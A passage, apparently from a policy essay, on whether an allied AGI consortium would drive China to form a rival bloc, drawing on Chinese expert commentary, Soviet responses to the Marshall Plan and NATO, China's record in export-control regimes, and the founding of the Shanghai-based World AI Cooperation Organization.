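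These experts would be a consortium's most promising contacts in China. One of them, Xiao Qian, had argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should build trust to deal with existential risks from AI. But Xiao's quoted comment on Amodei's essay in September 2026 was about Anthropic's commercial interests. Global Times chose that comment, and it may not represent Xiao's whole view. Still, a plan that combined safety with chip restrictions led an advocate of cooperation to question Amodei's motives in a state newspaper. A consortium with similar restrictions could lead others to respond the same way.

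Some scholars who favor contact with the United States expect little from it. Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, described the slowdown campaign as a contest over who gets to define AI safety. According to the summary in Huxiu's *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026), he thinks a binding agreement is out of reach because verification is difficult and touches on technological sovereignty. He expects only voluntary steps, such as reporting misuse and accidents to each other and arranging exchanges between scientists. Katzke and Futerman are much more hopeful about verification, but they mainly ask whether outsiders could detect huge data centers. Huang's objection is partly political, since even effective inspections would require each government to let a rival look closely at its most valuable technology.

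### Experts who think the focus on AGI is a mistake

A third group says that the Americans are pursuing the wrong goal. In *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, Hu compared American AI to an enormous brain with a feeble body. He thought American companies were investing in larger models while the country fell behind on electricity, manufacturing and practical uses. He argued that China was developing the brain and the body together, and cited 602 million users of generative AI in China at the end of 2025 and a forecast of more than 900 million for 2026.

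Suo (2026), in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”，专家：暴露了美方焦虑感，贼喊捉贼*, includes an interview with Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, who commented on American calls to coordinate with allies. In his view, Washington has realized that it can't deal with China alone and so has to hold its allies "hostage". On this account, an allied project would be a sign of American weakness. Wang recommended that China stay on its open-source path and develop independently, while setting rules to control the security risks of open models, and he didn't suggest a rival bloc.

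This group's views are the closest to current policy, but that doesn't show that its members influence policy. Commentators in state media often defend what the government has already decided. China also has a practical reason to play down the importance of ever-larger models, since American chip controls make it harder for China to train them. If Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted, fewer people might say that the Americans cared too much about computing power.

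One of Hu's columns suggests how this confidence could weaken. He cited a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which by his account discussed bombing Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first. He treated the report as an example of American arrogance and spent most of the column on why China was doing well. But such an attack would make sense only if AGI were worth a war, and a Chinese reader who took the threat seriously would have to ask whether the Americans knew something Hu didn't. If enough officials started asking this, they could turn to Zhu's proposal, which has a famous Chinese precedent.

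## The Marshall Plan, Comecon and the Warsaw Pact as precedents

Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union founded Comecon, an economic organization, after the Marshall Plan, and the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance, after NATO. These are probably the closest precedents for a Chinese bloc formed against an allied AGI consortium. The dates matter because Moscow answered some Western moves within days and others only after years.

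### From Marshall's offer to the Cominform

On June 5, 1947, US Secretary of State George Marshall offered American aid for a recovery program that European countries would draw up together. He excluded no country, so the Soviet Union could in principle take part. Britain and France invited the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Paris to discuss a joint reply.

Moscow was at first suspicious of the Marshall Plan but undecided. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky 1994) describes cables in which the Soviet ambassador in Washington warned of a West European bloc aimed at his country. But the economist Evgenii Varga told Molotov that the United States had to lend abroad to avoid a depression at home, which implied that a skillful negotiator might get American credits without accepting political conditions. On June 22 Molotov encouraged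 Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part in the program.

Molotov arrived in Paris with more than 100 advisers, which suggests he had not come only to refuse. He wanted each country to send Washington its own request for aid. Britain and France wanted a joint organization that would examine every country's resources and coordinate the requests. Molotov objected that this would violate national sovereignty. He also failed to get the assurances he wanted about German reparations. On July 2 he rejected the terms, and in his closing speech he predicted that the plan would split Europe into two groups of states.

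Even then, Moscow wanted its allies to attend the next conference, argue against the plan and walk out with as many other delegations as they could. It changed its mind within three days. On July 9 Stalin received a Czechoslovak delegation whose government had already accepted the invitation. Kaplan and Mastný, in *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan*, published the Czechoslovak minutes of the meeting. Stalin said that attending would be "a break in the front" and that friendship with the Soviet Union depended on the decision.

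The Czechoslovak ministers pointed out that 60–80% of their trade depended on the West. Stalin responded by offering to buy pipes, railway wagons and electric motors from Czechoslovakia and to supply 200,000 tonnes of wheat. The prime minister, Klement Gottwald, had said the country needed at least 300,000. Prague withdrew its acceptance the next day. Poland, whose foreign minister had expected to attend, also stayed away.

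The Soviet Union then drew these countries' trade toward itself through bilateral agreements known as the Molotov Plan. By August, Poland was redirecting its foreign trade toward Moscow, according to *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?* (Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, 2005). In September, nine European Communist parties founded the Cominform (Communist Information Bureau) to coordinate their policies. Andrei Zhdanov, the senior Soviet delegate, told them that the world had divided into two camps. Parrish and Narinsky found that this thesis was missing from early drafts of his speech, which suggests that Moscow was improvising.

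The new policy partly backfired. Zhdanov attacked the French and Italian Communists for cooperating with other parties, and violent strikes soon followed in both countries. The strikes moved the French and Italian governments to the right and closer to Washington. In February 1948 the Communists seized full power in Czechoslovakia, which ended the remaining opposition to the Marshall Plan in the US Congress.

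### Comecon, NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union and five East European states founded Comecon (the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance) in January 1949. It did little for years. Its council didn't meet between November 1950 and March 1954, and it had no charter until 1959. Members continued to trade mostly through bilateral agreements.

The United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the NATO treaty in April 1949. The Soviet Union protested but didn't set up a rival alliance. It already had treaties with its East European neighbors that covered what each side would do in a war, and had signed several of them in early 1948.

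After Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet leadership worried most that the West would rearm West Germany, at first through a proposed European Defense Community. In February 1954 Molotov proposed a European collective security treaty instead, and CVCE's *Draft general European Treaty on collective security in Europe* (1954) reproduces the text. The next month, in *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*, Molotov (1954) went further and advised the Soviet leadership to say publicly that it would consider joining NATO. He expected the Western powers to refuse, which would let Moscow say that the alliance was aimed against it. If they accepted, Soviet membership would change the nature of NATO.

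The Western governments rejected the offer on May 7. VoxUkraine's *The U.S. showed its hostile position by rejecting the USSR's NATO membership* argues that Moscow would have gained either way, since as a member it could have blocked NATO's decisions, which require consensus. Roberts (2008), in *A Chance for Peace?*, treats Soviet diplomacy in these years as a more serious campaign to end the Cold War. The memo is consistent with both views. Molotov wanted a propaganda success, but he also wanted to keep West Germany out of a hostile alliance, which a general European treaty would have done.

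The French parliament rejected the European Defense Community in August 1954, and that October the Western governments agreed to admit West Germany to NATO instead. In December the Soviet Union and its allies warned that they would organize their forces jointly if the agreement took effect. West Germany joined NATO in early May 1955. On May 14, the Soviet Union and seven other states signed the Warsaw Pact.

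History Today's *The Warsaw Pact* calls the alliance a "belated" counterpart to NATO. It also added little on paper, since the treaty was identical to the bilateral ones Moscow already had, according to RealClearHistory's *Warsaw Pact's History of Interventions* (2017). The preamble, reprinted in *The Warsaw Pact, 1955* (1955), calls for a security system open to every European state. One of the treaty's articles says the pact would lapse once a general European security treaty came into force.

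The historian Vojtech Mastny has argued that the Warsaw Pact began mainly as a bargaining piece, and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, hoped to give up an alliance he hardly needed in return for the end of NATO. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, the Soviet delegation proposed dissolving both alliances. The pact became a serious military organization only in the 1960s.

But from the start, the Warsaw Pact gave Moscow a new justification for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania. It had previously said they were needed to supply its forces in Austria, but the day after signing the pact, it agreed to withdraw those forces. When Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the pact, the Soviet army overthrew its government within days. So the pact may have been a weak answer to NATO, but the Soviet Union was willing to use force to stop members from leaving.

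### Whether the West provoked the Soviet bloc

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe put much of the blame on the West, arguing that Western governments designed the Marshall Plan's terms so that Moscow would refuse them. Before the Paris talks, the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, each told the American ambassador that they hoped the Soviets would not cooperate. They had invited Molotov largely because France and Italy had strong Communist parties, and openly excluding the Soviet Union could have caused a political crisis there. George Kennan, one of the plan's American designers, later said that "we put the Russians over a barrel".

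Cox and Kennedy-Pipe also argue that Stalin had good reason to avoid dividing Europe. The American economy was at least six times the size of the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union had just lost 27 million people in the war. In their view, he had been content with a sphere of influence in Eastern Europe and imposed tight control only after the talks failed.

The Soviet documents support part of this. Molotov's messages to Prague and Warsaw are hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow planned from the beginning to reject the aid. Parrish concludes that Soviet policy in 1947 was largely defensive and reactive, though he says the same of American policy. Geoffrey Roberts, in an earlier study of the Soviet archives, also treated the Marshall Plan as a turning point.

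Trachtenberg (2005), in *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, replies that the only cooperation Stalin wanted was to get aid without giving anything in return. He also doubts that Washington was seriously trying to free Eastern Europe. The first American paramilitary operation there, in Albania in October 1949, involved only a handful of people and failed. In his view, the events of 1947 followed naturally from the existing conflict.

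Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, adds that Germany was dividing before Marshall spoke. The wartime allies had agreed in 1945 to take reparations mainly from their own zones, and Britain and the United States had merged their zones' economies in January 1947. He also points to Hungary, where Stalin was tightening Communist control in May and June 1947 and forced Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy into exile. President Truman called the situation there "outrageous" on the morning of Marshall's speech. Parrish lists Nagy's fall among the consequences of the Marshall Plan, but it happened before the speech, so the Plan can't have caused it.

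Historians can't settle the question from the records they have. Most of Stalin's foreign policy papers were still closed when Bischof wrote, and Parrish found no record of how the Soviet leadership reached its decision on the Paris talks. The available evidence suggests that Stalin was already determined to dominate Eastern Europe, and that the Marshall Plan made him do it faster and more completely. Hungary is the best evidence for the first point, and the reversal over Prague for the second. A consortium could similarly speed up a Chinese AI effort that was already under way.

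### What Moscow reacted to most strongly

The Marshall Plan involved no weapons, yet the Soviet Union responded to it faster and more harshly than to openly anti-Soviet measures. When Truman promised in March 1947 to support countries resisting Communism, beginning with aid to Greece and Turkey, Stalin reacted mildly. When NATO was founded in 1949, he did not create a formal military alliance to counter it.

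The Marshall Plan was different because it offered aid to countries that Stalin meant to control. American money would have given Poland and Czechoslovakia a reason to turn their trade westward, and their eagerness to accept it showed that his control was incomplete. His fear of a shift toward the West was reasonable, since Bevin had discussed drawing East European states away from Moscow, and the Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* reports that American, British and French diplomats tried to attract the region's governments to the program.

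In their 1994 study, Parrish and Narinsky differ on how much this mattered. Parrish thinks Stalin might have accepted a Western bloc confined to Western Europe. Narinsky writes that any bloc led by the United States was "simply intolerable to Moscow". The long wait between NATO's founding and the Warsaw Pact's supports Parrish, because Moscow evidently could tolerate a Western alliance, even though it hated it. West Germany's entry into NATO is the main exception. It took nothing from the Soviet sphere, but it put German troops into a hostile alliance ten years after a war in which Germany had invaded the Soviet Union.

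| Soviet response | Date | Western move before it | Delay | Strength at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on Czechoslovakia and Poland | July 1947 | Failure of the Paris talks, July 1947 | About a week | Strong: both countries stayed out |
| Cominform | September 1947 | Failure of the Paris talks | Under three months | Moderate: it set a common line but could not stop the aid |
| Comecon | January 1949 | Failure of the Paris talks | 18 months | Weak: no charter for ten years |
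| Warsaw Pact | May 1955 | NATO's founding, April 1949, and West Germany's entry, May 1955 | Six years, and about a week | Weak as a military alliance: it mostly repeated existing treaties |

The formal organizations came late partly because Moscow could already give orders through Communist parties, bilateral treaties and the Soviet army. Anyone who watched only for a rival organization in 1947 and 1948 would have missed most of the Soviet response.

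### How far the comparison fits China

China has no equivalent of Eastern Europe in 1947. It doesn't station armies in its partners' countries or choose their leaders. Stalin didn't strictly need an occupation to keep Czechoslovakia out of the Marshall Plan, since Soviet troops had left at the end of 1945. But the Czechoslovak prime minister, Klement Gottwald, also led the Communist Party, and the country relied on Moscow for protection against Germany. China's partners depend on it mainly for trade and loans, and can usually find some of both elsewhere.

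Kazakhstan borders China and has signed up to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Beijing has apparently accepted this, whereas Stalin would not let Czechoslovakia attend even the opening day of the Marshall Plan conference. Pax Silica requires little of its members, so Beijing might object more to a consortium. Even then, it would have to persuade or pay Kazakhstan to stay out, because it could hardly order it to.

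The Soviet Union had little trade with the West to lose, but a closed bloc would put much of China's trade at risk. China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025, and many of its customers are American allies. China also has more to offer partners than Stalin, who had wheat but not enough of it. Its economy is roughly two thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, so it can compete for partners by offering loans, equipment and cheap AI models.

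The Soviet bloc became a closed group of captive states because Moscow could force its neighbors to join and stay. The prediction that a Western project would lead to such a bloc therefore doesn't carry over to China. If Beijing tried to build a bloc by persuasion, it would probably get a looser group whose members would keep dealing with the consortium whenever they gained by it.

A rival reacts most strongly when a coalition reaches into territory it considers its own, and this lesson does carry over. For China, that territory is above all Taiwan, and Belfield's and MacAskill's plans both leave room for Taiwan to take part. Beijing might tolerate a consortium of Americans, Japanese and Dutch much more easily than one that included Taiwan. It also couldn't respond as Stalin did in Prague, because it doesn't control Taiwan's government. It would have to pressure the island from outside with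 trade restrictions or military threats, which could be more dangerous than a rival AI organization.

The consortium's offers to poorer countries might give Beijing a milder version of the problem that the Marshall Plan gave Moscow. If AGI were as valuable as MacAskill expects, the benefits his plan offers to non-members could attract China's partners much as American credits attracted Poland and Czechoslovakia. Beijing would then have a reason to make counteroffers quickly, probably starting with bilateral deals on chips, data centers and loans. A new organization might come much later, or be mostly for show. (WAICO doesn't fit this pattern, since China proposed it months before Pax Silica began.) If AGI arrived within a few years of a consortium's founding, a counter-bloc that developed as slowly as Comecon would come too late to affect who built AGI.

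Moscow's public principles also did little to restrain it. In September 1947 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky told the UN General Assembly that the Marshall Plan violated the UN's principles and bypassed the organization (Vyshinsky (1947), in *Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*). That same month, the Soviet Union helped found the Cominform, which had only nine member parties. Beijing now makes a similar complaint about exclusive technology groups. China has more to lose from such an inconsistency, but the Soviet precedent is a reason not to rely too heavily on China's stated opposition to blocs.

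The Paris talks also show the risk of inviting China on terms it is unlikely to accept. Molotov objected to a joint body that would examine national resources, and a consortium would probably want to inspect Chinese data centers. Some form of inspection may be unavoidable, since nobody could verify a limit on training without it. But Bevin and Bidault hoped the Soviets would refuse, and Molotov learned from spies during the conference what the two had been discussing with the Americans. Beijing could similarly conclude that a consortium's invitation was meant to be refused, because the consortium's advocates have already published their reasons for leaving China out.

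China could also do as Molotov did in 1954 and publicly ask to join, in this case as a founder with enough votes to block major decisions. The consortium's members would then have to choose between giving their main rival a veto and refusing a request that many other governments would consider fair.

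## When China joined Western export control groups

China's history with Western-led groups that restrict technology is not much like Moscow's. After decades as the target of one such group, China joined two others and applied to a third between 1997 and 2004.

### COCOM and the China Committee

In early 1950 the United States and its allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what their companies could not sell to communist countries. After China entered the Korean War, the allies wanted harsher rules for China than for the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1952 they added a China Committee, CHINCOM. It first met on November 29, according to *The Consultative Group* (1955), a declassified US Department of Commerce study. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes CHINCOM as a punitive embargo over Korea and COCOM as meant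 for long-term competition with a superpower.

The "China differential", the gap between the export rules for China and those for the Soviet bloc in Europe, widened in August 1954, when the allies cut their embargo list for the Soviet bloc from about 260 items to about 170 but left the controls on China unchanged. Japan complained that some Western European goods now reached China through Eastern Europe, while Japanese companies gained no similar opening. The Commerce study predicted an "insistent clamor" for looser rules once tensions in Asia eased. Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957, and other members followed.

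These years provide little evidence about whether an embargo drives China to form a bloc, because China was already in one, having signed its alliance with the Soviet Union two years before CHINCOM existed. The 1970s are a better test, since by then China had broken with Moscow and COCOM still restricted sales to it. Around 1969 the allies had introduced a second differential, covering 42 items, to slow China's nuclear weapons program.

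China responded by buying from whichever ally would sell. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes a 1973 plan to spend $4.3 billion on foreign factories and machines, mainly from Japan and West Germany. In 1978 China's trade ministry said it would get American technology by "fully exploiting the conflict" between Washington and American business. The allies were competing for China's business, and by March 1975 they had dropped every item in the second differential except computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, COCOM's members agreed to treat China better than they treated the Soviet Union.

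In its first experience with a Western technology coalition, China could wait for the members to undercut each other. It was lucky to have a common enemy with them by the end, which it wouldn't have in a race for AGI.

### The groups China joined

COCOM closed in 1994. Five other groups relevant to China's later record restrict what their members export, mostly to keep dangerous technology from spreading. None of them was set up mainly against China.

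| Group | What its members control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear exports that need international inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Joined in October 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Nuclear exports, on stricter conditions, and related civilian technology | Joined in May 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Mainly missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and the technology to make them | Promised in 1991 to follow its guidelines; sought membership in 2004 without success |
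| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and technology with military uses | Outside |
| Australia Group | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Outside |

China joined the NPT in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2018). It then joined the Zangger Committee as part of a deal with the United States. The two countries had concluded a civilian nuclear agreement in 1985, but American companies couldn't export anything under it until the president certified China's conduct on nonproliferation, and for over a decade no president did. In 1995 the Clinton administration offered to put the agreement into effect if China took certain steps, including joining either the NSG or the Zangger Committee.

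China chose the Zangger Committee over the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) because it was building a reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, according to testimony in the US State Department's *State Dept. Recommends Broader Nonproliferation Role for China* (2004). The NSG forbids such sales unless the buyer opens its whole nuclear program to inspectors, which Pakistan refuses to do. The Zangger Committee requires inspection only of the exported items. China also agreed in October 1997 to end nuclear cooperation with Iran after finishing two minor projects, and canceled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant.

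The political scientist Evan Medeiros thinks access to American nuclear technology was only a minor motive for China. His *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002) drew on interviews with Chinese and American officials. China had cut back its plans for nuclear power and had already bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia. By 2002 it still hadn't bought an American one. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, mainly wanted a successful summit. His trip to Washington in October 1997 was the first state visit by a Chinese leader since 1985, and it followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and a military crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96. Jiang made the concessions on Iran over the objections of some in the military and the defense industry.

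By 2004 China seems to have wanted membership more for its own sake. It applied to the NSG on January 26 (Kerr and Boese, *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*), and the members accepted it on May 28 at a meeting in Gothenburg (China Daily, *China joins nuclear group*, 2004). In his testimony, the State Department's witness mentioned no American reward comparable to the 1985 agreement and said China "greatly desires" to take part in the nonproliferation system, though he had reason to stress China's good faith because he was trying to persuade a skeptical Congress. China had also spent years bringing its rules into line. In the 1990s an American negotiator had suggested that it adopt the NSG's list of dual-use items, which already existed in Chinese. The Chinese side said it couldn't slavishly copy others, but the list it then published matched the NSG's down to the indentations.

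### The Pakistani reactors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lets new members complete contracts they signed before joining. China's contract for a second reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, dated from 2000, so it qualified. But in 2010 China signed the main construction contract for a third and fourth reactor and argued that they qualified too, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. Hibbs writes in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011) that Beijing had agreed in 2004 not to export reactors to Pakistan. Washington wanted the NSG to decide the matter. The American Foreign Policy Council points out that China avoided asking for an exemption, which the group might have refused.

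China's foreign ministry insisted in 2016 that the sales followed the NSG's principles and were under international inspection, as Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* reported. The claim about inspection is true, and in March 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved inspections for a fifth reactor at Chashma, on which China and Pakistan broke ground in 2023, according to Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan's application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). The dispute is over the NSG's stricter rule. Washington weakened its own case in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India, Pakistan's rival, from it.

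Membership therefore didn't stop the nuclear trade that China seems to have valued most. Even so, China's exports had changed a great deal since the early 1980s, when Chinese organizations sold nuclear equipment without any inspection and directly helped Pakistan's weapons program.

### Missiles, where the bargain failed

In May 1991 the United States announced sanctions on two Chinese companies for sending missile technology to Pakistan. That November, Chinese officials promised Secretary of State James Baker that China would follow the MTCR's guidelines. They confirmed the promise in a letter the following February, and Washington lifted the sanctions that month. In November 1992 China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation center. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for an American sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

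New sanctions followed in 1993, and China made a clearer pledge in 1994. A year later, Chinese diplomats said for the first time that their promise had never covered the MTCR's annex, which lists the relevant equipment and materials. Chinese companies kept selling missile parts and production machinery to Pakistan and Iran.

In 1998 Washington offered to support China's membership in the MTCR and to let Chinese rockets launch more American satellites, but China declined. Medeiros explains that by then Beijing treated missile exports mainly as a way to argue about American arms sales to Taiwan, so a commercial reward couldn't settle the matter. China still gave some new pledges at the presidential summit that June, where President Clinton said publicly that the United States didn't support Taiwan's independence. But from late 1998 Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile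 program, and after NATO planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing suspended arms control talks.

When China finally sought membership in 2004, the members turned it away. They decide by consensus, and at their October meeting they couldn't reach one because some doubted China's export controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). Weeks earlier, the United States had sanctioned eight more Chinese companies. SpaceNews reported that the members avoided active discussion of the application at their next annual meeting, in September 2005.

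China didn't form its own missile suppliers' group in response to this rejection. In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China's controls were "basically in line" with those of the Western groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, with which China had only held talks.

### How much American pressure explains

Medeiros gives American diplomacy much of the credit for China's changes, but he found that they lasted only where Chinese officials had come to accept the goal. The officials accepted it for nuclear weapons but mostly not for missiles. He also found that Beijing treated several of its promises as favors to Washington that it could withdraw when relations soured. His study ends in 2001 and concentrates on American policy, so he may overrate what Washington achieved.

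China had its own strong interest in the nuclear rules. The NPT recognizes only five states as nuclear powers, and China is one of them. Each country that gave up the bomb made China's arsenal more valuable. China gave up some sales by joining the Zangger Committee and the NSG, but neither group limited its arsenal.

China also had few alternatives. In 1997 its economy was about a ninth the size of America's, and Russia, the obvious partner for a rival group of nuclear suppliers, already belonged to the NSG. China's restraint in the 1990s is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do now that it is much richer and has more to offer partners.

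### The turn after 2020

China has since become more willing to retaliate against foreign export controls. Its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, lets Beijing take countermeasures against any country that it thinks has abused export controls to harm China. Washington urged China throughout the 1990s to build a proper export licensing system, and Beijing now uses one to restrict minerals that American companies need.

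In 2021 China also took its complaint to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) says that nonproliferation arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States", and expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. Russia and Pakistan were among its 26 co-sponsors, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). China proposed the resolution soon after the announcement of AUKUS, and the United States voted against it in committee that November, as Huang reported. The Assembly adopted it on December 24 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted further versions in 2022 and 2024, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control.

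The resolution created no rival organization, and its main practical step was to ask the secretary-general for a report. China also kept its seat in the NSG, where it has blocked India's application since 2016 on the grounds that India hasn't signed the NPT. That is hard to reconcile with a demand that such groups be open to everyone, and China seems to object much less to exclusive groups when it is a member.

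### What an AGI project could offer

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) works by consensus, so China's seat gave it the same veto as the United States. Ordinary membership in MacAskill's project would give China no power to block anything. A consortium could offer China more votes, but enough votes for a veto would let it stop the project. Advocates want an allied project partly to keep China from controlling the result.

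A harder problem is that the nuclear groups mainly restrained other countries, whereas a training limit would restrain China. The nearest equivalent to the Nuclear Suppliers Group would be a separate agreement among the countries with the most advanced AI, including China, to stop the spread of models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Each country would keep its own frontier AI, as the nuclear powers kept their bombs. China might well join, although Chinese companies publish many of their best models and would have to withhold some. But the agreement wouldn't stop China from racing the consortium to AGI.

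The consortium would also need something to offer China. In 1997 Washington offered a summit and permission for exports that American companies already wanted to make, so it gave up very little. The obvious offer now is access to advanced chips, but every chip the allies sold would reduce the lead that the consortium exists to protect. Beijing might still value better relations with Washington, but those are difficult to offer alongside a project designed to stay ahead of China.

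The allies could more easily keep Taiwan out of the bargain. American arms sales to the island repeatedly damaged the missile talks, so MacAskill's decision not to make Taiwan a founder has some historical support. The allies could also build on the concern about losing control of AI that some Chinese experts already share, since agreement about the danger made the nuclear promises last.

But that agreement took a long time to develop. China joined the NSG nine years after Washington first suggested it, and even then sold Pakistan five more reactors, three at Chashma and two near Karachi. The other members could accept this because inspectors were watching the reactors. They would find it much harder to accept a secret training run if it produced the first AGI.

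## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China joined the nuclear groups after other countries had written the rules. For AI, it has founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and had 38 members by November 2026. WAICO is the closest thing to a Chinese-led AI coalition, so its history can help show whether American coalitions provoke Chinese ones.

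### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the proposal as having few logistical and administrative details.

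Xi Jinping promoted the idea of a World AI Cooperation Organization on November 1, 2025, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026, officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six signed through their embassies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

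Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6. Yicai (2026) reported that three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members and China was the first to ratify. He didn't name the 38th member. He also said China would keep working to set up the organization, so WAICO was still little more than an agreement.

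### What the agreement sets up

The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, and can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state can join WAICO. Its stated aims are to widen access to AI, close the gap between rich and poor countries, and make the technology safe and trustworthy. The agreement also commits WAICO to the principles of the UN Charter and to respect for national sovereignty.

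SESEC doesn't explain how the Council votes, who pays for the organization, or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If votes followed financial contributions, as in MacAskill's plan, China would probably dominate. With one vote per country, China could be outvoted. If the Council needed consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could stop China from turning WAICO against the United States. China would have some influence under any voting rule, because it hosts the headquarters and will probably pay much of the cost.

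WAICO can create working groups, so it could take on more than it does now. If Beijing wanted a joint computing project, the Council could probably start one without a new treaty.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists the first 37 members by region and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed on July 30–31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
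| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes none of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan and no member of the European Union. India is missing too, although it belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Thailand isn't on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference where Xi announced WAICO.

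A Chinese science exchange center estimated that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is actually about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. WAICO also appears to have less support than earlier Chinese initiatives. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Guangming Daily. Many governments that will endorse a Chinese text at the UN evidently hesitate to join an organization based in Shanghai, or at least are waiting to see what it does.

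### What it offers members

WAICO's first priority is helping members build their ability to use AI, through training, policy exchanges and joint research. It is also meant to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers and to encourage shared open-source work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonizing technical standards and making different countries' systems work together among WAICO's aims.

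Much of the aid associated with WAICO comes directly from China. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised are China's own pledge. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China plans to provide them through its cooperation centers with other groups of states, so it could keep the promise even if WAICO collapsed.

Neither SESEC nor RCC mentions joint training of AI models, a shared pool of computing power or any security commitment. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports a Chinese research institute's claim that WAICO has a dedicated fund for training and for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The same institute says WAICO will coordinate rules for classifying the risks of large models and organize joint responses to AI-enabled attacks. These may be plans or hopes, since the SESEC and RCC summaries don't mention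 them.

Some members want more from WAICO. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary of a report by Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. A fund for computing infrastructure would help meet Hun Manet's request, but data centers that run existing models for farmers and hospitals wouldn't bring China much closer to AGI. WAICO has so far promised to spread the use of systems that its members' companies build separately, not to build one together.

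### Forum, bloc or route for Chinese standards

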